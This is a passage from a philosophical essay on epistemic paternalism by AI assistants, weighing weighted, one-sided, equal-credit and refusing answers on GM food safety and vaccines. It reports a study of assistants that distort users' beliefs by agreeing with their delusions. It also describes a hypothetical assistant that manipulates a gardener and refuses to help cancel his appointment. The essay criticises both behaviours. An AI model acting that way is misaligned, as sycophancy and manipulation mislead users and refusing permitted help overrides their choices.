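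Censors who meet this standard today may not meet it in ten years. Mill's example was Newton's physics, which people could trust in 1859 because anyone was free to attack it. If the authorities had banned attacks on it that year, Joshi says, Einstein's theory would not have reached us, and we would now have less reason to trust Newton than people had then. Joshi's last claim seems too strong, because even under censorship, hearing no objections to a theory is very weak evidence for it rather than evidence against it.

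The argument is more convincing about GM food because the food changes. The claim that GM food is safe will soon cover crops that nobody had grown when experts last reviewed the evidence. It is like "it is raining", which Joshi says you can know by looking out of the window but are no longer justified in believing after a few hours in a basement. A developer that writes a one-sided answer into its rules and never checks it again will stop being justified in the same way. A weighted answer is easier to keep up to date because it commits the developer to reporting new objections.

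Joshi also imagines a censor who protects a useful belief and allows only criticisms strong enough to show that it is badly wrong. If the evidence is spread among many people, no single criticism will be strong enough, so the censor will silence them all and miss the pattern. Suppose 500 people get a rash after eating the same new GM maize, and each asks an assistant about it. The assistant can correctly tell each one that a single rash proves very little. But if it does nothing else, nobody will notice that there were 500, so it should also tell them where to report a suspected reaction.

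Joshi suggests a milder alternative that the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. An expert warns people that they will come across certain misleading evidence and tells them that researchers have already taken it into account. Weighted answers do this whenever they mention an alarming study and explain why it doesn't show what it seems to. The method has risks, because a guru can also use it by telling followers to expect lies from outsiders. So an assistant should explain what is wrong with the study where it can, and not only say that experts have dismissed it.

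### What people get used to

Simpson worries that widespread control of information would gradually damage the practice of inquiry. He argues that when experts consult the people they advise, people learn to listen, trust each other, try out ideas and understand more through conversation. A public that receives only selected information may lose these habits. He presents this as a risk and doesn't claim to have measured it.

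Of Simpson's examples, drug education is the closest to a real case. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that pupils might draw fewer wrong conclusions from the simple message that all drugs are bad than from an accurate account of doses and addictiveness. Simpson replies that such lessons may be one reason people have false beliefs about marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers. If a school presents marijuana as dangerous and says little about alcohol and painkillers, pupils may infer that those are safe. Simpson admits he hasn't surveyed the evidence.

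An assistant that always gave one-sided answers could have a similar effect. Someone who asked about GM food on Monday and sweeteners on Tuesday, and was told "yes, it is safe" both times, would learn that safety questions have short answers and that other people supply them. Weighted answers at least show that there was something to investigate, but they may not prevent the problem if users skip to the verdict. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that relying on AI systems could weaken people's reasoning, and that systems which solve problems before people have fully formulated them could weaken their curiosity too. That danger comes from convenience as much as from paternalism, so even a perfectly balanced answer could contribute to it.

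### Aird's puzzle

*A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (Aird, 2022) argues that even if withholding some evidence would improve people's beliefs, we shouldn't trust the institutions able to do it on a large scale. Aird's examples are governments and large companies that remove false claims about Covid-19 or ban the people who spread them. There is some evidence that such measures work. Aird cites a study in which sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75 per cent after the company banned advertising by fake news sites.

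Aird then argues that anyone who adopts such a policy should be well placed to act reliably in people's epistemic interests. Individuals don't have the power to carry it out widely, so governments and large companies would have to do it. But companies have a financial interest in keeping people on their sites, and Aird cites a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was helping the QAnon conspiracy theory grow and didn't fix the problem. Governments have also misled the public, as when they used manipulated evidence to justify the Iraq War. Aird concludes that nobody can safely use the policy, and that we therefore can't effectively combat the false beliefs.

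Aird suggests that conspiracy theories flourish when institutions are untrustworthy. If so, the places that most need epistemic paternalism have nobody fit to practise it. Waiting for institutions to become trustworthy may not solve this problem, because there would then be less need for epistemic paternalism.

AI developers fit this description fairly well, because they influence what enormous numbers of people read and they want to keep their users. Aird also imagines a government that gains the power to suppress misinformation during a pandemic, uses it well, and later uses it to silence journalists. Similarly, a developer that trains its assistant to omit alarming studies about food has a method that its next managers, or a government, could apply to studies on other subjects.

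But the conclusion that we can't combat the false beliefs is too strong. Aird accepts that there are other methods, such as fact-checking, and weighted answers are one more. Weighted answers don't remove anything, so users need to trust the developer less. They still have to trust it somewhat, because someone chooses which worries and studies the answer mentions, but abuse would be easier to spot because anyone can compare the stated reasons with what the studies found.

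### When users find out

A policy of withholding evidence may also stop working once people know about it. Joshi says in passing that if the public learned after an emergency what the authorities had withheld, people would presumably lose trust in the institutions they rely on for knowledge.

Such a loss of trust can be rational. Suppose a user has no idea whether researchers have found a problem with a new GM potato, and so has a credence of 0.50 that they haven't. The user asks an assistant, which mentions no problem. If the assistant reports 90 per cent of such problems and never invents one, its silence is ten times as likely when researchers have found no problem as when they have found one. The user's credence should rise to 10/11, or about 0.91.

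Now the user discovers that the assistant leaves out most alarming findings, and would have mentioned a problem only 20 per cent of the time. Its silence is only 1.25 times as likely if there is no problem as if there is one, so the user's credence that there is no problem should be about 0.56. Even if the potato is harmless and the assistant had nothing to hide, it can no longer reassure this user. The user also doesn't know which other subjects the policy covers, so may reasonably start to doubt what the assistant says about vaccines.

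A developer that uses weighted answers has less to lose if users discover its policy, because they have already seen the verdict and the reasons for it. Some GM sceptics will still trust the assistant less once they know that its developer generally sides with the toxicologists. But they will know roughly what to discount, unlike people who learn that an assistant has secretly left something out.

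### One policy for a billion people

If 1.2 billion people used the same assistant each week and one in a thousand of them asked about GM food, a single policy would affect 1.2 million people a week.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the policy gives 1.2 million people a week a wrong answer. The expected number of people misled is 60,000 a week. It would be the same if they were divided equally among 100 independent sources, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. But nearly all of those sources would almost certainly be right, and people who compared them would notice the disagreement. If everyone relies on one source and it is wrong, all 1.2 million are misled together and can't discover the error by comparing answers with each other.

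Users could try a competing assistant, but it may make the same mistakes. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, worry that if most people rely on AI agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, people will frame problems and weigh evidence in less varied ways. Knowledge from outside the mainstream could also become harder to find. Tailoring answers to each user wouldn't necessarily help. The researchers point out that an agent might filter out information as too complex or distressing for a particular person, who would then see a narrower range of views. Leaving out a complex finding so that the person wouldn't misunderstand it would be epistemic paternalism aimed at an individual.

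Marchal and colleagues don't recommend treating all views alike to avoid this. In their account, a competent agent can recognise a firm scientific consensus despite noisy debate at the fringes, and can explain why people disagree. It should also be able to show the evidence for its conclusion and say what would overturn it. A weighted answer on GM food could add that the verdict would change if a well-run feeding trial found harm and other researchers replicated the result. Users would then have some idea of how to tell if the assistant was wrong.

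### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how assistants affect people's beliefs in ordinary use, mostly found a different problem. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers were looking for "situational disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The ratings mainly concern the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user ended up believing.

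About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Counting moderate cases and all three kinds of harm, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for those on health and under 1 per cent for those on software development. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, there were signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The researchers think the true figure is probably higher, since people don't always come back to say what they did.

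Claude distorted beliefs most often by agreeing with users, for example by confirming their belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and less often by inventing false information. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. The share of such conversations also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

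Assistants therefore sometimes give users' own beliefs far too much credit, and users tend to like it. This is a reason to worry about a developer that drops weighted answers to please people who distrust GM food. The study is much less informative about the harm of withholding evidence. Claude rated Claude's conversations, and the main check was that over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale. More importantly, the rater saw only the conversation. It would probably have found nothing wrong with an accurate reply about soya that left out the weedkiller tests, and it would not have known what the councillor told the council.

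## How interfering with beliefs differs from interfering with choices

The councillor who asked about GM soya ended up mistaken about the spraying, but nobody stopped her from doing anything. Choice paternalism, such as a seat-belt law, restricts what people do, and philosophers have argued about it for much longer than about epistemic paternalism. An assistant could be guilty of either, since people often ask about food or medicine to make a decision.

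### The presumption of liberty

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act or omission must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, it must lack that person's consent, and the only reason for it must be the belief that it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. A town that forbids swimming when no lifeguard is on duty meets all three conditions if the swimmers' safety is its only reason.

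Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that people may press advice on an adult who hasn't asked for it, but insisted that "he himself is the final judge". His reasons were partly about knowledge. The person making a choice has the most at stake, and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Society has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be wrong in general or wrong only in his case.

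In *Paternalism*, an older essay with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. One appeals to the consequences of interfering, and can support only a presumption against it, because interference will sometimes do more good than harm. The other appeals to the absolute value of free choice, though Dworkin thinks even this argument permits some kinds of paternalism. Most philosophers accept at least the presumption, so anyone who interferes with an adult's choices needs a good reason.

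Jackson asks whether there is a similar presumption against interfering with people's inquiry, but doesn't answer. She notes that almost everyone who has written about epistemic paternalism defends some of it, though this may only be because philosophers like controversial theses. Mill's point about knowledge protects beliefs less than choices. You know better than any toxicologist whether you like tofu and how much you mind paying extra for organic food, but you probably don't know better whether a new gene produces an allergen. His point about general presumptions applies more easily to beliefs. A developer that assumes users will panic about weedkiller is relying on such a presumption, which was wrong in the councillor's case.

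### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill says that if a man is about to cross a bridge found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone who sees him may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Mill's reason is that liberty is doing what you want, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

Philosophers use this case to separate two views. A soft paternalist, in Dworkin's sense, would stop the man only to find out whether he knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, similarly describes the soft view as allowing interference only with actions that are not substantially voluntary. Bullock's distinction between soft and hard epistemic paternalism is slightly different,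 because it depends on whether the person is competent to direct their own inquiry.

Correcting a false belief resembles Mill's bridge case in that someone who asks whether GM food is safe wants the truth, just as the man wants to reach the other bank. But Mill's case justifies seizing the man only because there is no time to warn him. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks people should warn an adult and leave the decision to him, unless he is delirious or too agitated to think. An assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. The weighted answer is a warning with reasons, whereas leaving out the soybean with the nut allergen is closer to seizing the man. Mill's case therefore supports weighting the answer but gives very little support for omitting evidence.

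Distrust of GM food also differs from the man's mistake of thinking an unsafe bridge is safe. If the toxicologists are right, people who avoid GM food make the opposite mistake and think safe food is dangerous. They may pay more for groceries, but their mistake doesn't put their lives at risk. Few people would force a nervous walker across a sound bridge for his own good, though most would tell him that engineers had inspected it.

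If the man has read the warning sign but thinks the engineers are wrong, he has the information and doesn't believe it. If a soft paternalist could restrain him until he believed the sign, they could restrain anyone who disagreed with an expert, and soft paternalism would hardly differ from hard paternalism. It seems better to say that he knows enough once he has received the warning and the reasons for it in a form he can follow. The same applies to someone who still distrusts GM food after reading a good weighted answer.

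Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poisons without violating anyone's liberty, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that what they are buying is poisonous. This is probably too optimistic, since Bullock mentions smokers who would rather not see health warnings. But few people who ask an assistant whether something is dangerous can wish not to know the answer.

### Two assistants and a tetanus booster

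Suppose a gardener asks an assistant whether to have a tetanus booster. He has read that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease, and he hates needles. Tetanus comes from bacteria that live in soil, and it doesn't spread from person to person, so the decision mainly affects him.

One assistant tells him plainly that the claim about the vaccine is false and explains why. It adds that his arm may be sore, that serious reactions are very rare, and that tetanus is uncommon where most people are vaccinated but can kill. It helps him find a clinic if he wants the booster, and otherwise explains how to clean a deep cut and when a wound needs urgent treatment.

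A second assistant has instructions to get him vaccinated. It doesn't mention that the booster can cause a sore arm, and it describes deaths from tetanus in detail without saying how rare they are. When he decides against the booster, it refuses to help him write a message cancelling his appointment.

The first assistant is firmer about the facts than many people would be with a friend, but it leaves the choice to him. An older version of Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002) points out that people normally contrast paternalism with giving someone information and good arguments, though Tsai thinks giving reasons can sometimes be paternalistic. The entry describes manipulation as interfering with how someone decides, for example by deceiving them or playing on their emotions. The second assistant manipulates him in this way, and its refusal to help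 with the message makes his choice slightly harder to carry out. It is a choice paternalist if its developer wants only to protect his health, but it isn't an *epistemic* paternalist, because it makes his beliefs about the risks less accurate and doesn't aim to improve them.

London and Heidari (2023) hold in *Beneficent Intelligence* that an AI system assists someone only if it helps them pursue the plans and projects that matter to them. They warn that a system meant to assist people can end up treating them paternalistically. The gardener wants to keep gardening, stay well and avoid needles, and the second assistant has decided for him which of these matters most.

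An assistant can be firm about the risk of the booster and still defer to the gardener on whether to have it, because the right choice depends on what he wants and the risk doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his risk of tetanus is 10 in a million without the booster and zero with it, that the booster seriously harms 1 person in a million, and that he would mind either outcome equally. The booster then lowers his total risk by 9 in a million. If he would accept an extra risk of 5 in a million to avoid a needle, he should have the booster, and if he would accept 20 in a million, he should refuse it. But if he wrongly thinks the booster harms 50 people in a million, he will refuse it even if he doesn't mind needles, and the assistant can correct that belief without judging how much he should mind them.

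### When the facts nearly settle the choice

Someone who wants to avoid tetanus and doesn't mind needles has very little left to decide once the facts are clear. Dworkin's extreme example is a man about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. Telling him that he will fall is, in practice, the same as telling him not to jump. If he instead wants to jump because he thinks spontaneity is important, he has made no mistake about the facts.

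Dworkin uses the two jumpers to explain weak paternalism, which allows interference with people's means when those means would defeat their own ends, but not with the ends themselves. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly separates value judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own point of view from those that are mistaken only by an outside standard. Ben-Moshe includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self in the inner standard, which makes the distinction less protective than it sounds, because an interferer can always claim to speak for that self.

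An assistant that knows the gardener's aims can tell him what follows from them. If he has said that he badly wants to avoid tetanus and only slightly dislikes needles, "it's up to you" would be evasive, and telling him that the booster is in his interest would be more honest. If he hasn't said, the assistant can give conditional advice, for example by recommending the booster unless he minds needles a great deal. The gardener can still refuse in both cases. The clearer the facts are, the less excuse the assistant has for distorting them, because an accurate account will already persuade most people who share the assistant's assumptions about what matters.

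Whether to buy GM food usually depends on more than its safety. A user can accept everything toxicologists say about safety and still avoid GM food because they object to the seed companies, so an assistant that told them to buy it because it is safe would be going beyond the safety evidence.

### When other people could be harmed

The gardener's case is simpler than most vaccine decisions, which also affect other people. Suppose a mother asks whether to have her toddler vaccinated against measles, which is very contagious. Mill thought that once there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to someone else, the case is no longer one of liberty. If a man's extravagance leaves him unable to support or educate his family, Mill says society may punish him for failing them, though not for being extravagant. Likewise, somebody who urges the mother to vaccinate for the toddler's sake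 isn't being paternalistic towards her.

Protecting a toddler from measles is less clearly paternalistic than protecting smokers from cigarettes, because a toddler can't consent to the risk. Dworkin describes a law that stops companies from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers. He calls this impure paternalism because the law restricts more people than it protects. He still counts it as paternalistic because smokers consent to the risk, unlike people who breathe a factory's fumes. In this respect, a toddler is more like someone living near the factory.

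Contagion is another reason that has nothing to do with the mother's own good. Mill held that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Similarly, a nurse in a care home may have a duty to avoid infecting patients, which a gardener who works alone doesn't have. But Mill also thought society should put up with harms that are merely possible and affect nobody in particular. Whether refusing a vaccine does only this kind of harm depends partly on how well the vaccine prevents transmission, and an assistant can report the evidence on that.

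An assistant may therefore, without being paternalistic, tell the mother that her child could give measles to babies too young for the vaccine, and refuse to help her forge a vaccination certificate. She can take the risk to the babies into account or ignore it. The assistant may refuse to help with the forgery because it would deceive the nursery and could endanger other children.

These reasons don't justify lying to the mother about side effects. The lie might not be paternalistic, since it would be meant to protect other people, but a reason to restrict what people do isn't automatically a reason to deceive them. Dworkin notes that Kantians rule out lying even to prevent harm to others. People with less strict views can still think lying is a bad way to answer a mother who could read the evidence herself. A developer would have even less of a defence for hiding alarming studies about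 GM food, because someone who avoids GM food rarely endangers anybody.

### Jackson's dilemma about motives

A developer that wants parents to have accurate beliefs about measles almost certainly also wants fewer children to catch it. Jackson argues that most supposed cases of epistemic paternalism have mixed motives like these. Schools teach pupils about drugs mainly so that they won't take them. Regulators want buyers to have true beliefs about products mostly because those beliefs affect what people buy. She finds purer motives in a few abstract subjects. For example, a philosophy professor might interfere with students' inquiry only so that they will understand a debate in metaphysics better.

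If epistemic paternalism requires purely epistemic motives, it almost never happens, and most of the standard examples don't qualify. If mixed motives are enough, it is unclear how it differs from ordinary paternalism or why it should need its own justification. Jackson considers requiring the epistemic motive to be the weightier one, or to be strong enough to have produced the interference by itself. She later assumes that an act with mainly non-epistemic motives doesn't count, and accepts that this may make epistemic paternalism rare.

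The second half of the dilemma seems easier to accept. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition already allows mixed motives, because it requires an interference to aim at epistemic improvement "exclusively or not". Choice paternalism has the same difficulty. Dworkin's third condition includes the words "only because", and he wonders whether this is too strong, since legislators often have several reasons for passing a law. Those mixed motives don't usually stop people from telling a seat-belt law from a tax.

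An assistant's corrections can also show which motive dominates. A second gardener might believe that everyone who catches tetanus dies, and so be hurrying to get a booster. A developer that cares mainly about accurate beliefs would want the assistant to correct this mistake even though it leads to a sensible choice, whereas one that cares mainly about vaccination would leave it alone. On GM food, a developer could check whether its assistant corrects users who think GM crops have ended hunger as readily as users who think the crops cause cancer. If it corrects only the second group, the developer probably has some aim besides accuracy.

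### Bullock's dilemma about value

Bullock raises a different problem by asking why better beliefs are worth having. One answer is that they contribute to wellbeing, either because they lead to other good things or because knowing the truth is itself part of a good life. Another is that they are valuable in themselves, so an ignorant person would be *epistemically* better off with knowledge even if their life didn't improve. She argues that either answer makes epistemic paternalism hard to defend.

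If better beliefs matter because they contribute to wellbeing, epistemic paternalism is a branch of general paternalism, which interferes with people for any part of their good. Bullock compares it to "dental health" or "good night's sleep" paternalism. It would be absurd to allow interference for the sake of people's teeth but not for any other part of their wellbeing. Anyone who interferes for the sake of wellbeing as a whole must accept that false beliefs sometimes promote it. Doctors have given patients saline injections as painkillers and performed sham operations, and on Bullock's account these treatments work only because the doctors deceive the patients. Telling patients about a medicine's side effects can cause them. An inflated opinion of yourself may protect you from depression. Governments have lied about drugs to scare people away from them, and Bullock says that if the lies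 improved people's lives, a paternalist of this sort couldn't object that they left the public misinformed.

Suppose a woman's doctor has given her sugar pills for back pain, and they have helped. She asks an AI assistant whether they contain a painkiller. If the assistant's only aim is her wellbeing, it has some reason to say yes.

Bullock thinks that paternalists of this sort could rule out such falsehoods only arbitrarily. This is slightly overstated, because people have reasons not to lie that are unrelated to epistemic paternalism. Kantians object to lying whatever its purpose, and consequentialists can point out that nobody could rely on an assistant that lied whenever it expected a lie to help. A developer could therefore promote wellbeing while following a general rule against deception, and weighted answers would easily fit this policy. One-sided answers are harder to defend on the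 same grounds, at least for GM food. If true beliefs matter only because they make people's lives better, correcting a belief that costs most people only a little money can't justify much interference.

The other half of the dilemma assumes that better beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock then asks whether they are valuable enough to outweigh personal sovereignty, which is a person's right to decide matters that mainly concern themselves. In her example, someone plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, though you have no interest in quantum mechanics and knowing it will make no difference to your life. You gain many true beliefs, but the interference still seems wrong. She concedes this isn't a devastating objection, but thinks defenders of epistemic paternalism have to explain what is wrong with the intuition.

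Jackson agrees about the lectures, but says it is much less clear that giving you a book on quantum mechanics would be wrong. The epistemic benefit could be the same, but the book interferes less because you can put it down. The lectures case therefore combines a very intrusive method with knowledge you don't want, so we can't infer much from it about a small interference with someone who has asked a question. A modest epistemic benefit may be enough to justify a weighted answer on GM food. Secretly leaving out the soybean is more like the lectures, since the user can't refuse an omission they don't know about.

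### Croce's reply

Croce accepts that if personal sovereignty always takes priority, nobody can justify epistemic paternalism. But he thinks sovereignty is only one way to understand autonomy. He takes another from Feinberg, who describes autonomy as a condition people can have to different degrees. It involves the ability and opportunity to choose rationally, and it requires virtues such as good judgement, self-discipline and intellectual courage. Croce argues that interfering with someone's inquiry can be justified when it improves their beliefs and makes them more autonomous in this sense, even if it makes them less happy.

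Croce applies this to Sarah, who grew up with conspiracy theories about the CIA. Her friend Mary shows her evidence against them, although Sarah has asked her to avoid the subject, and gives her articles on how closed communities keep out contrary information. Sarah may become anxious and start to doubt people she loves, so her life may get worse. Croce still thinks Mary is right, because Sarah can now decide for herself how to manage her wellbeing. He considers the physics lectures unjustified, since knowing quantum mechanics doesn't make the sleeper more autonomous.

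People have made similar arguments about choices. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Arneson (1980) writes in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Dworkin concluded restrictions on liberty may be justified if they make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life.

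Croce explains why Sarah's case differs from the sleeper's, but his reply may justify too much interference. Almost any important false belief makes a person slightly worse at running their life, so someone who interferes could nearly always claim to be increasing that person's autonomy. Croce also admits that his examples may be cases of soft paternalism, because if Sarah needed Mary's help to become autonomous, perhaps she wasn't competent to direct her own inquiry. He is content with either conclusion, since he thinks Mary's action is justified in both cases. But Sarah might care whether Mary has overruled a competent adult or judged her friend incompetent.

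Mary's method also matters. She gives Sarah more evidence and explains why Sarah hadn't seen it before. In Croce's other main example, Kate withholds information instead. She knows that her colleague Jerry is biased against women who apply for jobs, so she gives him CVs with the personal details removed. Jerry makes fairer decisions but gets no better at judging applicants, and Croce agrees that this example doesn't settle the matter. Kate's best defence, which Croce mentions in a note, is about harm to others, since the applicants have a right to a fair assessment.

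A weighted answer is like what Mary does, and leaving out the soybean is like what Kate does, except that there are no applicants to protect. Croce's argument therefore supports adding evidence more than removing it. But its support for adding evidence is weaker in the GM food case than in Sarah's, because most people who distrust GM food haven't grown up in a closed community and can easily find people who disagree with them. One more correction will probably do little for their autonomy, so the benefit would not justify pressing the evidence on someone who had asked not to hear it.

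### Equal status

Some philosophers object to paternalism even when it succeeds. Jonathan Quong argues that it is presumptively wrong because it denies a person's status as a free and equal citizen. Turner disagrees with him, and in *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the comparative version, the paternalist claims to have better judgement or more willpower than you, and so denies that you are equals. In the other, the paternalist demeans you by treating you as unable to pursue your own good rationally, whether or not they think they would do any better.

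Either version depends on a negative judgement about your abilities, and correcting a factual mistake needn't involve one. A mechanic who tells you that your brakes are worn knows something you don't, but can still think you capable of deciding what to do about it. Giving a weighted answer on GM food also treats the user as capable, because there would be little point in giving reasons to someone who couldn't follow them. A developer that leaves out the soybean because users would give it too much weight has judged that they can't assess the evidence properly. Quong's argument was about people's ability to advance their own interests, but it seems to apply to this judgement about their reasoning too.

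Turner replies that it is hard to see why acting on a justified judgement about someone's abilities should be wrong. If readers do overreact to a certain kind of study, believing that they do isn't in itself an insult. Turner thinks that worries about moral status are more plausibly worries about *social* status, such as the stigma of being singled out as needing protection. On this view, paternalism isn't inherently disrespectful, though the people who practise it may be.

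Quong also objects that general policies are disrespectful because they ignore differences between people. Turner argues that a government shows more respect by keeping its distance than by examining each citizen's weaknesses. This is a reason for a developer to give everyone the same evidence about GM food, and not to have the assistant infer from someone's earlier messages how much evidence they can handle. But an omission can still do harm when it applies to everyone, since a rule to leave out the soybean case for the sake of anxious users would also keep it from a toxicologist.

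Turner adds that a government that believes it can do better *for* people must reassure them that it doesn't secretly believe it is better *than* them. An assistant has the same problem whenever it tells someone they are wrong. If a user is worried about allergic reactions to GM food, it can say that researchers have looked for them and report what they found, without adding that the worry is a common misconception among people who don't understand science.

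## When the interference would be justified, and who may carry it out

Leaving out evidence needs more justification than telling someone they are wrong about GM food, which needs little. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) points out in *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism* that defenders of epistemic paternalism must do more than show that it isn't inherently wrong. They must also state the conditions that would justify it and find cases that meet them.

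### Goldman's limits

Goldman did not give controllers a general licence to withhold evidence. Bernal and Axtell report that he thought the case for doing so had to take account of the controller's status and power, how much it controls, and the rights of citizens. He also thought the topic mattered. Above all, the controller needs expertise. Croce quotes him as saying that "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert". An expert, in Goldman's sense, either has true answers to the core questions in a field or has the capacity to find them.

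A judge in a criminal trial mostly stays within these limits. The judge controls what twelve jurors hear about one case, and only until the verdict. Lawyers for both sides know what the judge has excluded and can object, and a higher court can reverse the decision. A developer that keeps its assistant from ever mentioning the soybean with the nut allergen controls what far more people hear, for as long as it likes, with nobody in the conversation to object.

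The topic counts in the developer's favour because food safety has recognised experts and accepted ways of checking their claims. By contrast, few people would let anyone, however learned, decide what adults may hear about religion. But Goldman gives no formula for applying his limits, so two people could agree that a developer has good toxicologists and too much power, and still disagree about whether it may leave out the soybean.

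### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks people need some epistemic paternalism because they are both biased and overconfident. According to the summary of his book, we can see why other people should take advice and use aids to reasoning, but we tend not to see why we should. Offering help is therefore not enough, since many who need it will turn it down. In one of Croce's examples, a health department makes clinicians use statistical models for diagnosis because they would overrate their own judgement if they were free to ignore the models.

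This argument applies only partly to GM food. Someone who asks an assistant about it has already sought help. Many people who distrust GM food have never come across the research, so they need information more than protection from their own reasoning. The argument better fits a user who insists on seeing the raw studies and is sure they can interpret them.

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes two conditions that are together enough to justify an interference. Under the burden-of-proof condition, those who want to interfere must be able to argue from the available evidence that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit" "compared to relevant alternatives". Good intentions alone don't meet this condition. Bullock imagines a man who believes that a malevolent force reverses whatever he tells people, so he tells you that smoking is harmless in order to teach you that it is harmful. He means to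 improve your beliefs but has no good reason to think he will. A developer that had never tested its belief that users panic at the word "allergen" would also fail to meet the burden of proof.

If the condition requires that an omission be very likely to help "everyone" together, it would rule out almost any policy for the public. Even if the omission had a 97 per cent chance of helping each user, independently of the others, the chance that it would help all of a thousand users would be practically zero. It is more reasonable to require that each person be very likely to benefit, and Croce takes Ahlstrom-Vij to have statistical evidence about large groups in mind. But on this reading, a policy with the same 97 per cent chance could pass and, if 1.2 million people asked about GM food each week, still leave about 36,000 of them no better off, or worse off.

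The requirement that the interference do better than the alternatives is harder to meet. A one-sided answer might well leave users with more accurate beliefs than no answer would, but it must also do better than a weighted answer that mentions the soybean and explains why it is reassuring.

The alignment condition requires that reasons unrelated to the accuracy of people's beliefs either support the interference or have no bearing on it. In a passage that Bullock quotes, Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government with complete control over the news and the schools. It could remove all misleading information and require everyone to use the most reliable scientific methods. This might make people's beliefs much more accurate, but there would still be strong reasons not to let any government have so much control.

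Ahlstrom-Vij's condition requires us to know only whether each reason favors or opposes the interference. He rejects weighing the epistemic benefits against the other drawbacks because it is often unclear how to compare them. We would have to decide, for example, how much loss of trust in an assistant is acceptable in exchange for correcting a thousand beliefs about maize.

Bullock replies that a competent adult's personal sovereignty is always a reason against interfering with them for their own good. If so, no such interference could meet the alignment condition. Ahlstrom-Vij admits that an interference may sometimes be justified without meeting it, when the reason against is weak, but thinks such cases are unusual. Bullock thinks they are normal and would return to weighing the reasons for and against. Her criticism seems right for cases like an assistant giving a weighted answer before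 the user has had time to think. The user has some grounds for complaint, but hardly enough to stop the assistant from answering.

### Croce on who should interfere

Croce agrees that the person interfering needs good reasons to expect a benefit, but argues that expertise in the subject is neither sufficient nor necessary for having them. The supervisor who blurts out the solution to Joseph's problem is an outstanding mathematician, but never considers whether he would understand the problem better if she left him alone. In an earlier version of Croce's anonymous CV case, a recruiter called Emma knows no more about hiring than her colleague Frank, but she has noticed his bias against women and found a way round it.

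Croce then changes one detail so that Emma knows Frank is suspicious of his colleagues and will stop trusting her if she does this. Croce no longer thinks she is justified in doing it anyway, although the CVs are the same and Frank's choices may be just as good. An assistant could be in a similar position with users who already suspect that technology companies hide things from them. Leaving out the soybean is riskier for these users than for users who trust the company.

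Experts need curiosity, creativity and other qualities that help them make discoveries. Someone who interferes with another person's inquiry needs different ones, such as sensitivity to what that person is trying to learn, intellectual generosity, and the practical wisdom to know when to leave them alone. Croce uses the term "epistemic authority" for someone who knows more than you and has some sensitivity to your needs. He doesn't think this is enough to qualify someone to interfere, because an authority might help you achieve something worthwhile while depriving you of something better. He requires a "virtuous paternalist interferer", who is better placed than you on the matter, uses a wide range of these qualities to decide how to intervene, and reaches that decision through competence instead of luck.

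Croce imagines a doctor who tells a patient his good test results, against his wishes, because she rightly thinks the news will help him. Unknown to her, someone has swapped the results with another patient's, which happen to be identical. What she says is true only by luck, so she isn't justified. An assistant that called GM food safe only because its instructions came from a seed company would also be right only by luck.

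### The four answers side by side

The table applies these tests to an ordinary adult who asks whether GM food is safe to eat. It assumes that the toxicologists are right and that the developer wants to improve the user's beliefs. The one-sided answer leaves out the soybean to make sure the user agrees with the experts.

| Answer | Goldman's limits | Burden of proof | Alignment | Croce's requirement |
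|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Passes: it relies on real expertise and hides nothing | Probably passes: replies to people's worries seem to correct beliefs, but nobody has tested all four answers together | Passes, unless a slight intrusion on the user's thinking counts as a reason against | Passes if the assistant adjusts to what the user wants to know |
| One-sided | Doubtful: the experts are good, but the control is hidden and affects millions | Fails: there is no good evidence that it does better than a weighted answer | Fails: it risks users' trust and deprives them of facts they may need | Fails: the developer chose the omission without knowing the user |
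| Equal-credit | Fails: it leaves out the experts' verdict and makes a true belief less likely | Fails: experiments on false balance mostly point the other way | Fails: there is no good epistemic reason for the other reasons to align with | Fails: the user can't tell which list is stronger |
| Refusal | Fails: the assistant withholds what it knows and users gain nothing | Fails: a short answer would help more | Fails for the same reason as the equal-credit answer | Fails, unless the assistant really has nothing useful to say |

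A weighted answer needs to pass these tests only if it interferes with the user's inquiry. The first row is for people who think it does.

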